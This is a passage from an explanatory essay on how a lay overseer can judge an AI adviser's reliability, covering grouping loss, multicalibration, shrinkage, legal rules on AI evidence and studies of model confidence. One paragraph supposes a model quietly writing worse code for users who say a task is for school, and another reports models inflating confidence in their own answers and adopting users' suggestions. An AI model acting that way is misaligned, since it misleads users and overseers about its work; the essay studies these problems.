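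This is the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn illustrated in the nineteenth century with an invented example. In it, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite advice for an English person with tuberculosis. Figures for English people with tuberculosis would be more useful, if anyone had collected them, but those people also differ in age, stage of the disease and many other ways.

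Epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, has its own version of this problem, called the generality problem. Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that every such process belongs to many types at once. A man who looks out of his window and comes to believe there is a maple tree outside is using his eyesight, using his eyesight in daylight, and classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves. These types differ in reliability, so we can't use Goldman's theory to judge whether the belief is justified until somebody specifies which type counts.

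A type of belief-forming process can be too broad or too narrow to give a useful measure of reliability. If the type is eyesight, a careful look at noon counts as no more reliable than a glimpse at dusk. If the type is so narrow that it contains only this one belief, its reliability is 100% when the belief is true and 0% when it is false. Conee and Feldman argued that nobody had found a principled way to choose a type in between.

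A lay overseer only needs a class of past claims that predicts well, which is less than Conee and Feldman wanted. They were looking for the one type that determines whether a belief is justified. Engineers can test how well different classes predict by sorting the first half of the adviser's record in different ways and seeing which sorting best predicts the second half. The class can also depend on what the adviser asserted. Its record on claims that a pipe is failing, for instance, already reflects how rarely pipes fail, so the overseer wouldn't need to correct it for the base rate. Testing cannot always settle the choice, because two classes may have predicted equally well in the past and still give different predictions about Mill Lane.

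### How one average hides two records

Suppose testers check 1,000 of an adviser's claims and find that 776 of the 800 claims about common facts (97%) and 124 of the 200 citations (62%) are true. Since 900 of the 1,000 claims are true, the adviser would be perfectly calibrated if it attached 90% confidence to every claim. But a user who relied on that figure would trust the factual claims slightly too little and the citations far too much, expecting 20 false citations when there are 76.

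Grouping loss is the increase in error from judging claims of differing reliability as one group. On these claims, a flat 90% has a Brier score of 0.0900, while using 97% for facts and 62% for citations scores 0.0704. The difference of 0.0196 is the grouping loss, and it equals the average squared distance between 90% and the true rates, 0.8 × 0.07² + 0.2 × 0.28². A check of overall calibration cannot detect this loss, because 90% of the claims are in fact correct overall.

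*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of grouping loss in models that generate text. Chen and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people, and scored each answer by how consistently the model repeated it. Overall, the scores were close to the share of answers that were correct. Broken down by nationality, they were still satisfactory for Americans and French people but badly wrong for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The scores were also less accurate for obscure people than for famous ones.

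The average grouping loss in that experiment was only about 0.002, out of a Brier score of 0.114. This is a minimum estimate averaged over everyone in the test, so it can be low even when a user who asks only about Chinese scientists gets nearly useless confidence scores. Newer models outperform Mistral-7B and may have different weak spots, but a good average can hide those too.

### Calibrating many groups at once

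Confidence scores are multicalibrated if they are calibrated within each of many groups of claims, including groups that overlap. Of the claims that an adviser scores at 80%, 80% should be true within each group, such as citations, engineering claims, and claims about events before 1950. Algorithmic fairness researchers introduced the idea in 2018 because predictions that are accurate on average can still be biased against people of a particular sex or race.

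Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied multicalibration to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They pointed out that a model could be perfectly calibrated overall but systematically overconfident about citations for mathematical theorems and underconfident about the capitals of US states.

If no claim belonged to two groups, testers could correct each group separately. But a citation to an engineering journal is both a citation and an engineering claim, and a correction to one group can spoil the scores in the other. The standard algorithm therefore works in rounds:

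1. Round every confidence score to a fixed grid, such as tenths of a percentage point.
2. For each combination of a group and a score, find the gap between that score and the share of those claims that are true. Square the gap and multiply it by the fraction of all claims that fall into the combination.
3. Take the combination with the largest result and move its claims to the share that is true, rounded to the grid.
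4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total error in every group is below a chosen tolerance.

To illustrate the rounds, suppose that 100 of the 200 citations and 200 of the 800 common facts are about engineering. 48 of the engineering citations are true, as are 76 of the other 100 citations. Among the common facts, 188 of those about engineering are true, as are 588 of the other 600. Every claim starts at 90%, the tolerance is 0.001, and the groups are facts, citations and engineering claims.

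| Round | Claims corrected | Number | Old score | New score | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All citations | 200 | 90% | 62% | 0.0157 |
| 2 | All common facts | 800 | 90% | 97% | 0.0039 |
| 3 | Engineering claims scored 62% | 100 | 62% | 48% | 0.0020 |
| 4 | Citations still scored 62% | 100 | 62% | 76% | 0.0020 |

Round 3 creates the error that round 4 corrects. Moving the engineering citations to 48% leaves only the other 100 citations at 62%, though 76% of them are true. The algorithm stops after round 4, leaving the engineering facts at 97%, though only 94% are true, because that gap contributes less than 0.0002. For the councillor, the biggest change is to the 2019 journal article on lead pipes, which falls from 90% to 48% because it is an engineering citation.

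Each correction lowers the Brier score by the amount in the last column, and together they lower it from 0.0900 to 0.0665. Since the score cannot fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop. Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4 ÷ α² rounds, where α is the tolerance. That is four million rounds here, so the limit proves that the algorithm stops but is little help in estimating how long it takes.

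The algorithm needs a list of groups and a set of claims that somebody has already marked true or false. Fairness researchers could use categories already in their data, such as sex or race, but questions to a chatbot come without such labels. Detommaso and colleagues tried making groups in two ways, by clustering questions with similar meanings and by having the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. They also found that the basic algorithm tends to overfit, or adjust scores to accidents in the test data, because a group may contain only a handful of claims with the same exact score. They therefore corrected all the claims in a group that scored at or below a given level together, so that each correction drew on more data.

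Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, applied multicalibration to single claims within longer answers. They had language models write biographies, split the text into separate claims, and grouped the claims by attributes of the person, such as sex. Ordinary calibration worked well over the whole dataset but poorly within some groups. Using the group information improved calibration both within the groups and over the whole dataset, so the improvement in the smaller groups did not make calibration worse in the larger ones.

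Multicalibration protects only the groups on the list. In the example, a user who asks about engineering facts still gets a slightly inflated score, and so would a user whose questions belong to a group that nobody thought of.

### Grouping answers by how the model reasoned

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) used those steps to group answers. The researchers collected answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on four standard sets of knowledge questions. A language model then answered yes-or-no questions about each chain of thought, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or weighed several plausible answers. The researchers ran the correction algorithm on these groups and groups based on topic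 together.

The clearest example comes from questions about computer security. After calibration by topic alone, one batch of answers was well calibrated overall, with an average confidence of 76.1% and 74.7% of answers correct. But where the model had weighed several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the other 53 answers. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups, so it was too high in the first and too low in the second. These errors cancelled out, so a calibration check on the whole topic could not detect them.

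The batch contained fewer than 100 answers, and Fedorova and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so the results on the full question sets are better evidence. On those sets, adding reasoning groups to topic groups cut the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%. Reasoning groups alone did better than topic groups alone on three of the four sets. The uncorrected scores did worse on three of the sets than a flat 50% for every answer would have, so some kind of calibration was badly needed.

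How a model reached an answer can therefore be a better guide to the answer's reliability than its topic. The method relies on a stable statistical link between features of the text and errors, so it can work even if the chain of thought is not an accurate account of how the model works. Some kinds of training can weaken that link, though. The method also needs marked answers to the kind of questions that users will ask, and Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor built on trivia may do badly on politics. The councillor has no such data, so the adviser's maker would have to build the predictor and show her the results.

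### Narrow classes and small samples

Narrowing the class makes the past claims more relevant but leaves fewer of them. The class closest to the Mill Lane claim contains only five claims, and an adviser whose true accuracy in that class was anywhere from about 15% to 95% could plausibly have got three of them right. If the 70% record on lead pipes comes from 100 claims, the plausible range is only about 60% to 79%. However, some of those pipes were in sand or gravel.

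Statisticians often compromise by shrinkage, which pulls the result from a small sample towards a broader average. They treat the broad average as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations, called the prior, and add the new results to it:

estimate = (n₀ × p₀ + k) ÷ (n₀ + n),

where p₀ is the broad average, n₀ is the number of observations it is worth, and k is the number of true claims among the n in the narrow class. If the adviser's general record of 90% is worth ten observations, it counts as nine true claims out of ten. Adding three out of five gives 12 out of 15, or 80%, rather than the 60% that the five claims suggest on their own. As the sample grows, the prior matters less.

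| Claims checked in the narrow class | True | Share true | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 90% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 80% |
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 65% |
| 500 | 300 | 60% | 60.6% |

The weight given to the prior should depend on how much the adviser's true accuracy varies between classes. If it varies around 90% with a standard deviation of nine percentage points, the prior should count as about ten observations. If the standard deviation is only three points, a bad result in one class is more likely to be bad luck, so the prior should count as about 99 observations. Three correct claims out of five would then lower the estimate only to about 89%.

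The result also depends on the choice of broad average. The councillor already knows that the adviser does worse on lead pipes, so 70% is a better starting point than 90%. Ten observations at 70% plus three out of five gives 10 out of 15, or 67%. Shrinkage therefore reduces the reference class problem but does not remove it, because somebody still has to choose the class to shrink towards. Engineers with enough data can shrink in layers, pulling the record for lead pipes in clay towards the record for all lead pipes, and that record towards the one for all pipes.

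### Why no record can guarantee a single claim

Two advisers could give the same correct answers to a million questions, and then one could be right and the other wrong on the councillor's next question. Because their records are identical, she cannot work out from the record alone which adviser she is consulting. A longer record would not help unless it included the question she is asking.

Detommaso and colleagues give two reasons why we can't find a true probability for each separate answer. The answer to a particular question may just be right or wrong, so that its probability is 1 or 0, much as in Conee and Feldman's narrowest type. Even where a probability in between makes sense, learning the right one for every answer generally requires observing every possible pair of question and answer. Calibration and multicalibration are achievable because they require only that the scores be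 right on average over a group.

To judge a single claim by an adviser's record, an overseer has to assume something about how the claim relates to that record. Usually she assumes that the new claim is like a random draw from the same pool as the past ones. If 62% of the adviser's past citations were correct, she can then be 62% confident in a new citation she knows nothing else about. Conformal methods use a similar assumption to guarantee a maximum error rate, but that rate is also an average over many answers. Another common assumption is that the adviser is about equally reliable on similar questions, so its record on lead pipes in gravel is some evidence of its reliability on lead pipes in clay.

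Either assumption can fail. Users may ask harder questions than the testers did, or the maker may have changed the model since the tests. Forensic scientists face the same problem, as Biedermann explains in *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*. A validation study might measure how often fingerprint examiners are right, but trust in one examiner's report also depends on whether the case falls within the range of conditions the study covered. It can be difficult to decide what that range is and whether a given case falls within it.

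Biedermann concludes that more testing of this kind is necessary but will never be enough to settle how accurate an individual report is, whether it comes from a person or a machine. Test results are only one part of the reasoning needed to judge a single report. For the burst mains, the councillor also needed the base rate.

### Track records by topic

Even without guarantees, a record that separates topics is more useful than a single average, especially because people often carry trust from one topic to another. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a browser tool that would give readers such a record for public figures and organisations. The tool would collect a person's past statements, sample specific claims with their dates, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions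 against later events, and the promises against what the person did. Readers would see a rating for each type of claim, and might learn that a chief executive is reliable on one subject but regularly overpromises on another.

Forethought, a research organisation, considers the tool more or less feasible with current technology. A useful record might require checking a few hundred to tens of thousands of claims, costing between a few cents and hundreds of dollars in total. Vague claims are harder to check, and Forethought suggests averaging over their plausible meanings. For controversial subjects, users could choose which sources to trust. People might try to improve their ratings by making only dull, safe claims or by deleting old mistakes, so the tool would have to track both habits. The greater obstacles may be social, since people with poor ratings would have reason to discredit the tool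 or sue its makers.

The same design could cover AI advisers, though a rating for one version of a model may not apply to the next. The language model that does the scoring may also be less reliable on some topics than on others.

Forethought's tool would need somebody to choose the topics. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) describes a system that needs no list of topics. A central language model answers questions with advice from six other models. After each question, the system learns which answers were correct. To estimate how reliable an adviser will be on a new question, it gives most weight to the adviser's results on questions that produced similar patterns of activity inside the central model. It also considers the content of the adviser's answer. Each adviser's estimate starts at 50%, and each new result changes it less as evidence accumulates, which is another form of shrinkage.

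The system also decides whether to use any advice at all. The better someone already is at a question, the more reliable an adviser has to be to be worth consulting. Suppose the central model is right 60% of the time on its own and 90% of the time with trustworthy advice, and that bad advice lowers its accuracy by 20 points, to 40%. If T is the chance that the advice is trustworthy, the model's expected accuracy with advice is 0.9 × T + 0.4 × (1 − T), which exceeds 60% only if T is above 40%. If the model were right 80% of the time on its own, and bad advice again lowered its accuracy by 20 points, to 60%, T would have to be above 67%.

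Feng and colleagues tested the system by replacing a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. On their harder question sets, a central model called Qwen3-14B was right 66.5% of the time without advice.

| Share of advice replaced | Accuracy when the model reads all advice | Accuracy with BaRe-Mem | Questions on which BaRe-Mem uses advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
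| 50% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 100% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

The central model needed the option to ignore every adviser. A version that weighted the advisers by reliability but always had to use their advice eventually did worse than the central model alone. A ranking shows only which adviser is best, and on some questions even the best adviser is not good enough.

A lay overseer could copy the principle more easily than she could copy the system. In these tests, the correct answer was available soon after each question, while the councillor may wait years to find out whether a forecast was right. The calculation also requires her to know how accurate she is without advice, and she may have a poor idea of that.

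It may be worth recording what the user said each task was for, as well as its topic, because an adviser's work could vary with both. Suppose a model wrote working code for 80 out of 100 tasks when users said it was for a business, but for only 60 of the same tasks when they said it was for a school, and did not tell them about the difference. A record sorted only by topic would show a 70% success rate, which is too low for business users and too high for school users.

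A gap like this would be in the quality of the model's work, not the truth of its factual claims, so it would not by itself show that the councillor would get a different legal limit if she gave a different purpose for asking. But it would mean that two tasks that look alike to a tester can belong to different classes for a reason unrelated to their difficulty or subject.

### Validity in general and validity in one case

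Courts must judge single expert opinions, and their rules include a version of the same distinction. In a 2016 report on forensic methods, which Biedermann discusses, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies have shown that it can in principle be reliable. It has validity as applied if the examiner used it properly in the case at hand. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert witnesses in US federal courts, has similar requirements. The testimony must be the product of reliable principles and methods (part (c)), and the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of them to the facts of the case (part (d)).

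Suppose the town sues a contractor over the Mill Lane pipe, and an engineer testifies that an AI system found it was failing. Part (c) would require the town's lawyers to provide evidence that such a system can detect failing lead pipes. Part (d) would require evidence that the engineer had used it properly on this pipe, for example with readings from the right sensors. The court would then be judging the claim by the system's proper uses in cases like this one, a narrower reference class than everything the system does. The evidence still would not give the probability that the pipe was failing, because a sound method sometimes gives a false result even when used carefully.

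Rule 702 has a gap when no expert testifies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition system but has no idea how it works. The rule does not clearly apply to that witness. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, according to the abstract of an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

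The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close the gap. It would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence that a party presents without an expert. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public could comment on the draft from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem yet for a rule to solve, but many, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said courts were already seeing such evidence, especially in criminal cases.

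In May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend action on Rule 707 for the time being and revised the draft for further study. The new version refers to artificial intelligence instead of machines and still requires both a reliable method and a reliable application to the facts. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests as such proof. These would be good evidence that a system works in general, but could not alone show that somebody had used it properly in the case at hand.

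Rule 707 is not in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put its earliest possible start more than three years away. The Standing Committee, which oversees the rule-making process, also declined to move it forward in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write rules for AI.

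Bellin would close the gap by extending the rule against hearsay, which generally bars witnesses from testifying about what another person told them. He would treat AI output the same way, with exceptions for the more trustworthy kinds. The committee had thought the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

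## What a model's own confidence says about a claim

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is of a claim. If the councillor asks her AI adviser how confident it is that the town laid its lead pipes in 1938, it might answer "95%". Researchers have four other ways to get a confidence score from a model. They can read the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer, have it judge whether the answer is true, count how often it gives the same answer when they repeat the question, or measure activity inside the network. These scores often differ for the same claim, and all of them can be high when the claim is false.

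### Reading the model's probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. To measure the model's confidence in its answer to a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 100%. Suppose A gets 72%, B, C and D get 8% between them, and other tokens get the remaining 20%. The model's confidence in A is then 72 ÷ 80, or 90%.

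This works less well when the model answers in its own words. "1938", "in 1938" and "they date from 1938" mean the same thing, but the model splits its probability among them, so each can have a low probability even if no other date is likely. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, list this problem and two others: nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible correct answer, and the training that makes a model useful distorts the probabilities.

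A base model has only learned to predict text, and companies turn it into a chatbot with further training called instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. In their usual chat format, the tuned models were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the base models, but their calibration error was about 16 points higher.

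Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the model has written "therefore the answer is C", it will give C a high probability in its final answer, however poor the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, where they had planned to use token probabilities as a main measure.

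Researchers can correct overconfident probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) applied it to 554 decisions by GPT-4.1, of which 53% were correct. Scaling lowered the average probability from 97% to 53%, but the new probabilities were no better at identifying the wrong decisions (AUROC was 0.64 before scaling and 0.62 after).

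### Asking the model about its answer

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method called P(True) in 2022. They give the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability of the token "true". Because the score comes from one token, the different ways of writing an answer, such as a date, no longer matter. But the same model produces and scores the answer, so if it learned a false date in training, it will probably give that date a high score.

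The councillor got verbalised confidence, which is a model's own statement of its confidence in words or as a number. Lin and colleagues (2022) and Tian and colleagues (2023) helped to establish the method, which works with any chatbot, including the many whose makers hide the token probabilities. But the number is just more generated text, and a user cannot inspect any calculation behind it. Models also round their stated confidence. On one of Michael and colleagues' question sets, ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of answers, and reasoning models in 61%.

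A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept each question and answer fixed and asked for confidence again in different words, or asked how likely the answer was to be wrong instead of right. These changes moved the stated confidence for 4% to 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold. An overseer who checks everything below 80% would check a somewhat different set of claims depending on how she asked.

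### Asking the same question again

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose researchers ask it for the date of the pipes ten times and get 1938 seven times, 1936 twice and 1942 once. The agreement score for 1938 is 70%.

Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed a related measure called semantic entropy. It first groups the answers by meaning, so that "1938" and "in 1938" count as the same answer. If the groups contain shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the answers, the semantic entropy is

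−(p₁ × ln p₁ + p₂ × ln p₂ + …).

If ten answers are grouped by meaning and the groups hold shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten meant different things. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded answers would score 2.30 even if they all gave the date as 1938.

Semantic entropy measures the spread over all possible answers to a question, so it is the same whichever answer the model gives. It is 0.80 whether the adviser told the councillor 1938 or 1942, although 1938 has much more support. Hu and colleagues call this spread "uncertainty" and call the probability that one particular answer is correct "confidence". A lay overseer deciding whether to believe a claim needs to know the confidence.

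Meyer and colleagues compared three signals on 99 trivia questions, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model stated its confidence along with its answer, then in a separate request rated the probability that the answer was true, and then answered the question three more times.

| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Sonnet 5 | Brier score, DeepSeek Flash | Brier score, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
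| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Separate rating of whether it is true | 0.920 | 0.959 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.057 | 0.148 |

DeepSeek Flash got 91% of the questions right and Sonnet 5 got 92%. Using those percentages as the confidence in every answer would have produced Brier scores of about 0.083 and 0.074. DeepSeek's separate ratings scored worse, at 0.132, even though they ranked right answers above wrong ones very well. They averaged only 78%, far below its 91% accuracy.

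Agreement was the weakest signal for ranking answers because the models often repeated their mistakes. All three extra answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Unanimous agreement could therefore have been at most 2.25 times as likely for DeepSeek's correct answers as for its errors, and at most 4 times as likely for Sonnet's. Repeated answers from one model support a claim only to the extent that the model is less consistent when it is wrong.

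With so few errors, the exact figures could easily change in a larger test. They also depend on accurate marking. The automatic marking had rejected some correct answers, so the models seemed to be 86% and 88% accurate until Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand. Marking a confident correct answer as wrong makes a model look overconfident.

### Confidence on easy and hard questions

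Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

One of the sets, LifeEval, lets researchers compare a model's stated confidence with a known probability for each question, which is rarely possible. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, then asks the model to guess the age at death and state how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the actual probability from US life tables.

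The models' stated confidence averaged 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Confidence changes less than accuracy as questions become harder, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

An overseer therefore can't correct an adviser's stated confidence by subtracting its average overconfidence. Subtracting nine points every time would lower the 34.2% to about 25%, still far above 9.6%, and would move the 80.5% further from 92.0%. Her correction has to depend on how hard the question is, which she may be unable to judge. The reasoning models needed much less correction. On LifeEval, their stated confidence averaged 53.5%, compared with a true figure of 54.2%, while the other models' averaged 66.5%, compared with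 52.8%.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that its answer was right. A volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

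| Who answered | Share right | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. They give first place to Claude Opus 4.6, but its lead on the Brier score disappears when both scores are rounded, and it is smaller than the variation between runs. The middle of the table is better evidence that accuracy and calibration come apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate, but Gemini's confidence was much less useful. If it had said 69% every time, its Brier score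 would have been about the same.

Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random among four options and says 25% each time. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the answers it rated 80% or higher were often wrong. A user can't assume that a newer or more accurate model will give better confidence scores.

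### What else moves stated confidence

Models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separately showed a model each of the four options for a question, once as the model's own earlier reply and once as part of the user's message, and asked how confident it was that the option was correct. Across the six open models, confidence was higher for "own" answers by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 points with stated percentages, and 27 points with labels such as "very high". For GPT-5.2, the increases were 8, 11 and 22 points.

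Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the total averaged about 198% to 315%, depending on the method. When they appeared in the user's message, it averaged about 135% to 243%.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' prompts listed an answer without endorsing it, whereas users in the sycophancy tests said what they believed. This finding is therefore compatible with the evidence that models adopt answers users suggest. The councillor could use the same method by opening a new conversation, pasting in the question with the answer "1938", and asking how likely that answer is to be correct, without saying that she thinks it is right. The number she gets will probably be lower and better calibrated, though it may not be much better at separating true claims from false ones.

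Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked whether a model's stated confidence is mainly an estimate of whether its answer is true. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence without knowing what would come next. Later, each model saw its answer again and had to either commit to it, which meant a fictitious user would receive it, or say "I don't know". The earlier confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

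That gap alone does not prove much, because it could appear even if a model's stated confidence were an honest but imperfect estimate of truth. If the model committed whenever its stated confidence was above 70%, that confidence would predict the choice perfectly but would predict correctness only as well as the evidence allowed. Kumaran tested this explanation on the four models that did not reason in writing, by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. Under this explanation, the remainder should have predicted neither the choice nor correctness. It still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance.

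When the adviser gives the councillor a confidence of "95%", the number partly reflects how readily it will stick to its answer. The number also carries some information about whether the answer is true, and for reasoning models it may be the best signal available. In four of seven comparisons on such models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

How well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones depends heavily on the questions. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.77 across Kumaran's tests, far below the 0.94 to 0.96 that Meyer and colleagues found. Most of Kumaran's questions were much harder than the trivia that DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5 answered. The councillor's question about her own town's pipes is obscure, so Kumaran's lower range is probably the better guide.

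### Looking inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers its network computes as it processes text. To build a probe, researchers record the activations for many answers already labeled right or wrong, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from the activations. They can then apply the formula to new answers. Marks and Tegmark, in work from 2023 and 2024, found that such formulas could separate simple true statements from false ones.

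Probes have so far been worse at predicting correctness on harder questions. Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4's activations immediately after it answered. One predicted whether the model would later commit to the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. The other predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66, about the same as the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that activations just before a model answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the model's calibrated token probabilities.

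A model's activations can still contain useful information that its stated confidence leaves out. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), activations recorded just after an answer predicted which errors a model could correct, while its stated confidence did not.

A probe needs access to the model's internals and a set of answers marked right or wrong, so the adviser's maker would normally have to build it. It may also fail on unfamiliar questions. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cite several studies in which probes generalised poorly, and doubt that models contain a single signal of truth that works for every obscure fact.

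### Self-knowledge or a shared sense of difficulty

A model's confidence might reflect how hard a question is for language models in general, or the particular strengths and gaps of that model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for self-knowledge specific to each model. They asked 20 models about questions on general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Each model predicted, yes or no, whether it could answer each question correctly without certain extra help, such as a reference passage. They then tested whether it could.

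The researchers first assumed that a model answers yes whenever a hidden score is above that model's cut-off. On general knowledge, a single scale of difficulty shared by all the models accounted for about 55% of the variation in these scores. Questions that were harder for one model were mostly harder for the others, but the models differed in how readily they answered yes.

They also compared the models in pairs. If the models knew their own abilities, Claude should have done better than Gemini on questions that Claude said it could answer and Gemini said it could not. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the relationship between the models' predictions and their performance averaged 0.037 for general knowledge. Even this small relationship disappeared when the two models were about equally accurate overall.

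Competition mathematics was only an apparent exception. Moran and Whiting read the models' replies and found that reasoning models were often solving the problem when they were supposed to judge only whether they could. The relationship was significant only in pairs where one model did this and the other did not.

Finally, for each set of questions, they asked one or two models each yes-or-no question 20 times and compared the share of yes answers with the average view of all the models. On general knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku's own answers predicted its accuracy with an AUROC of 0.62, while the average view of all the models reached 0.75. The average was better in six of the seven comparisons and practically equal in the other.

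However, the yes-or-no design can hide a model's self-knowledge. A perfectly calibrated model that is 95% confident on 100 questions and 55% confident on another 100 will get 95 and 55 of them right. Its confidence has an AUROC of 0.77. If someone asks only whether it can answer each question, it will say yes all 200 times, because its confidence is always above 50%. Those answers have an AUROC of 0.50. Repeating the question 20 times helps only if the model sometimes changes its answer, and Moran and Whiting repeated it with only a few models, most of them from 2024.

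The models also gave their judgments before they had tried the question, whereas an overseer wants to assess an answer she already has. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.50 before it solved them and 0.79 afterwards, though the difference was modest for recalling facts. Moran and Whiting excluded knowledge a model gains by working on the problem because they wanted to study self-knowledge, but the councillor has no reason to exclude it.

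A different kind of test supports the same conclusion, at least for older models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's accuracy better than Llama did. If Llama had information about its own mistakes that Qwen lacked, it was not enough to make up for Llama being the weaker model.

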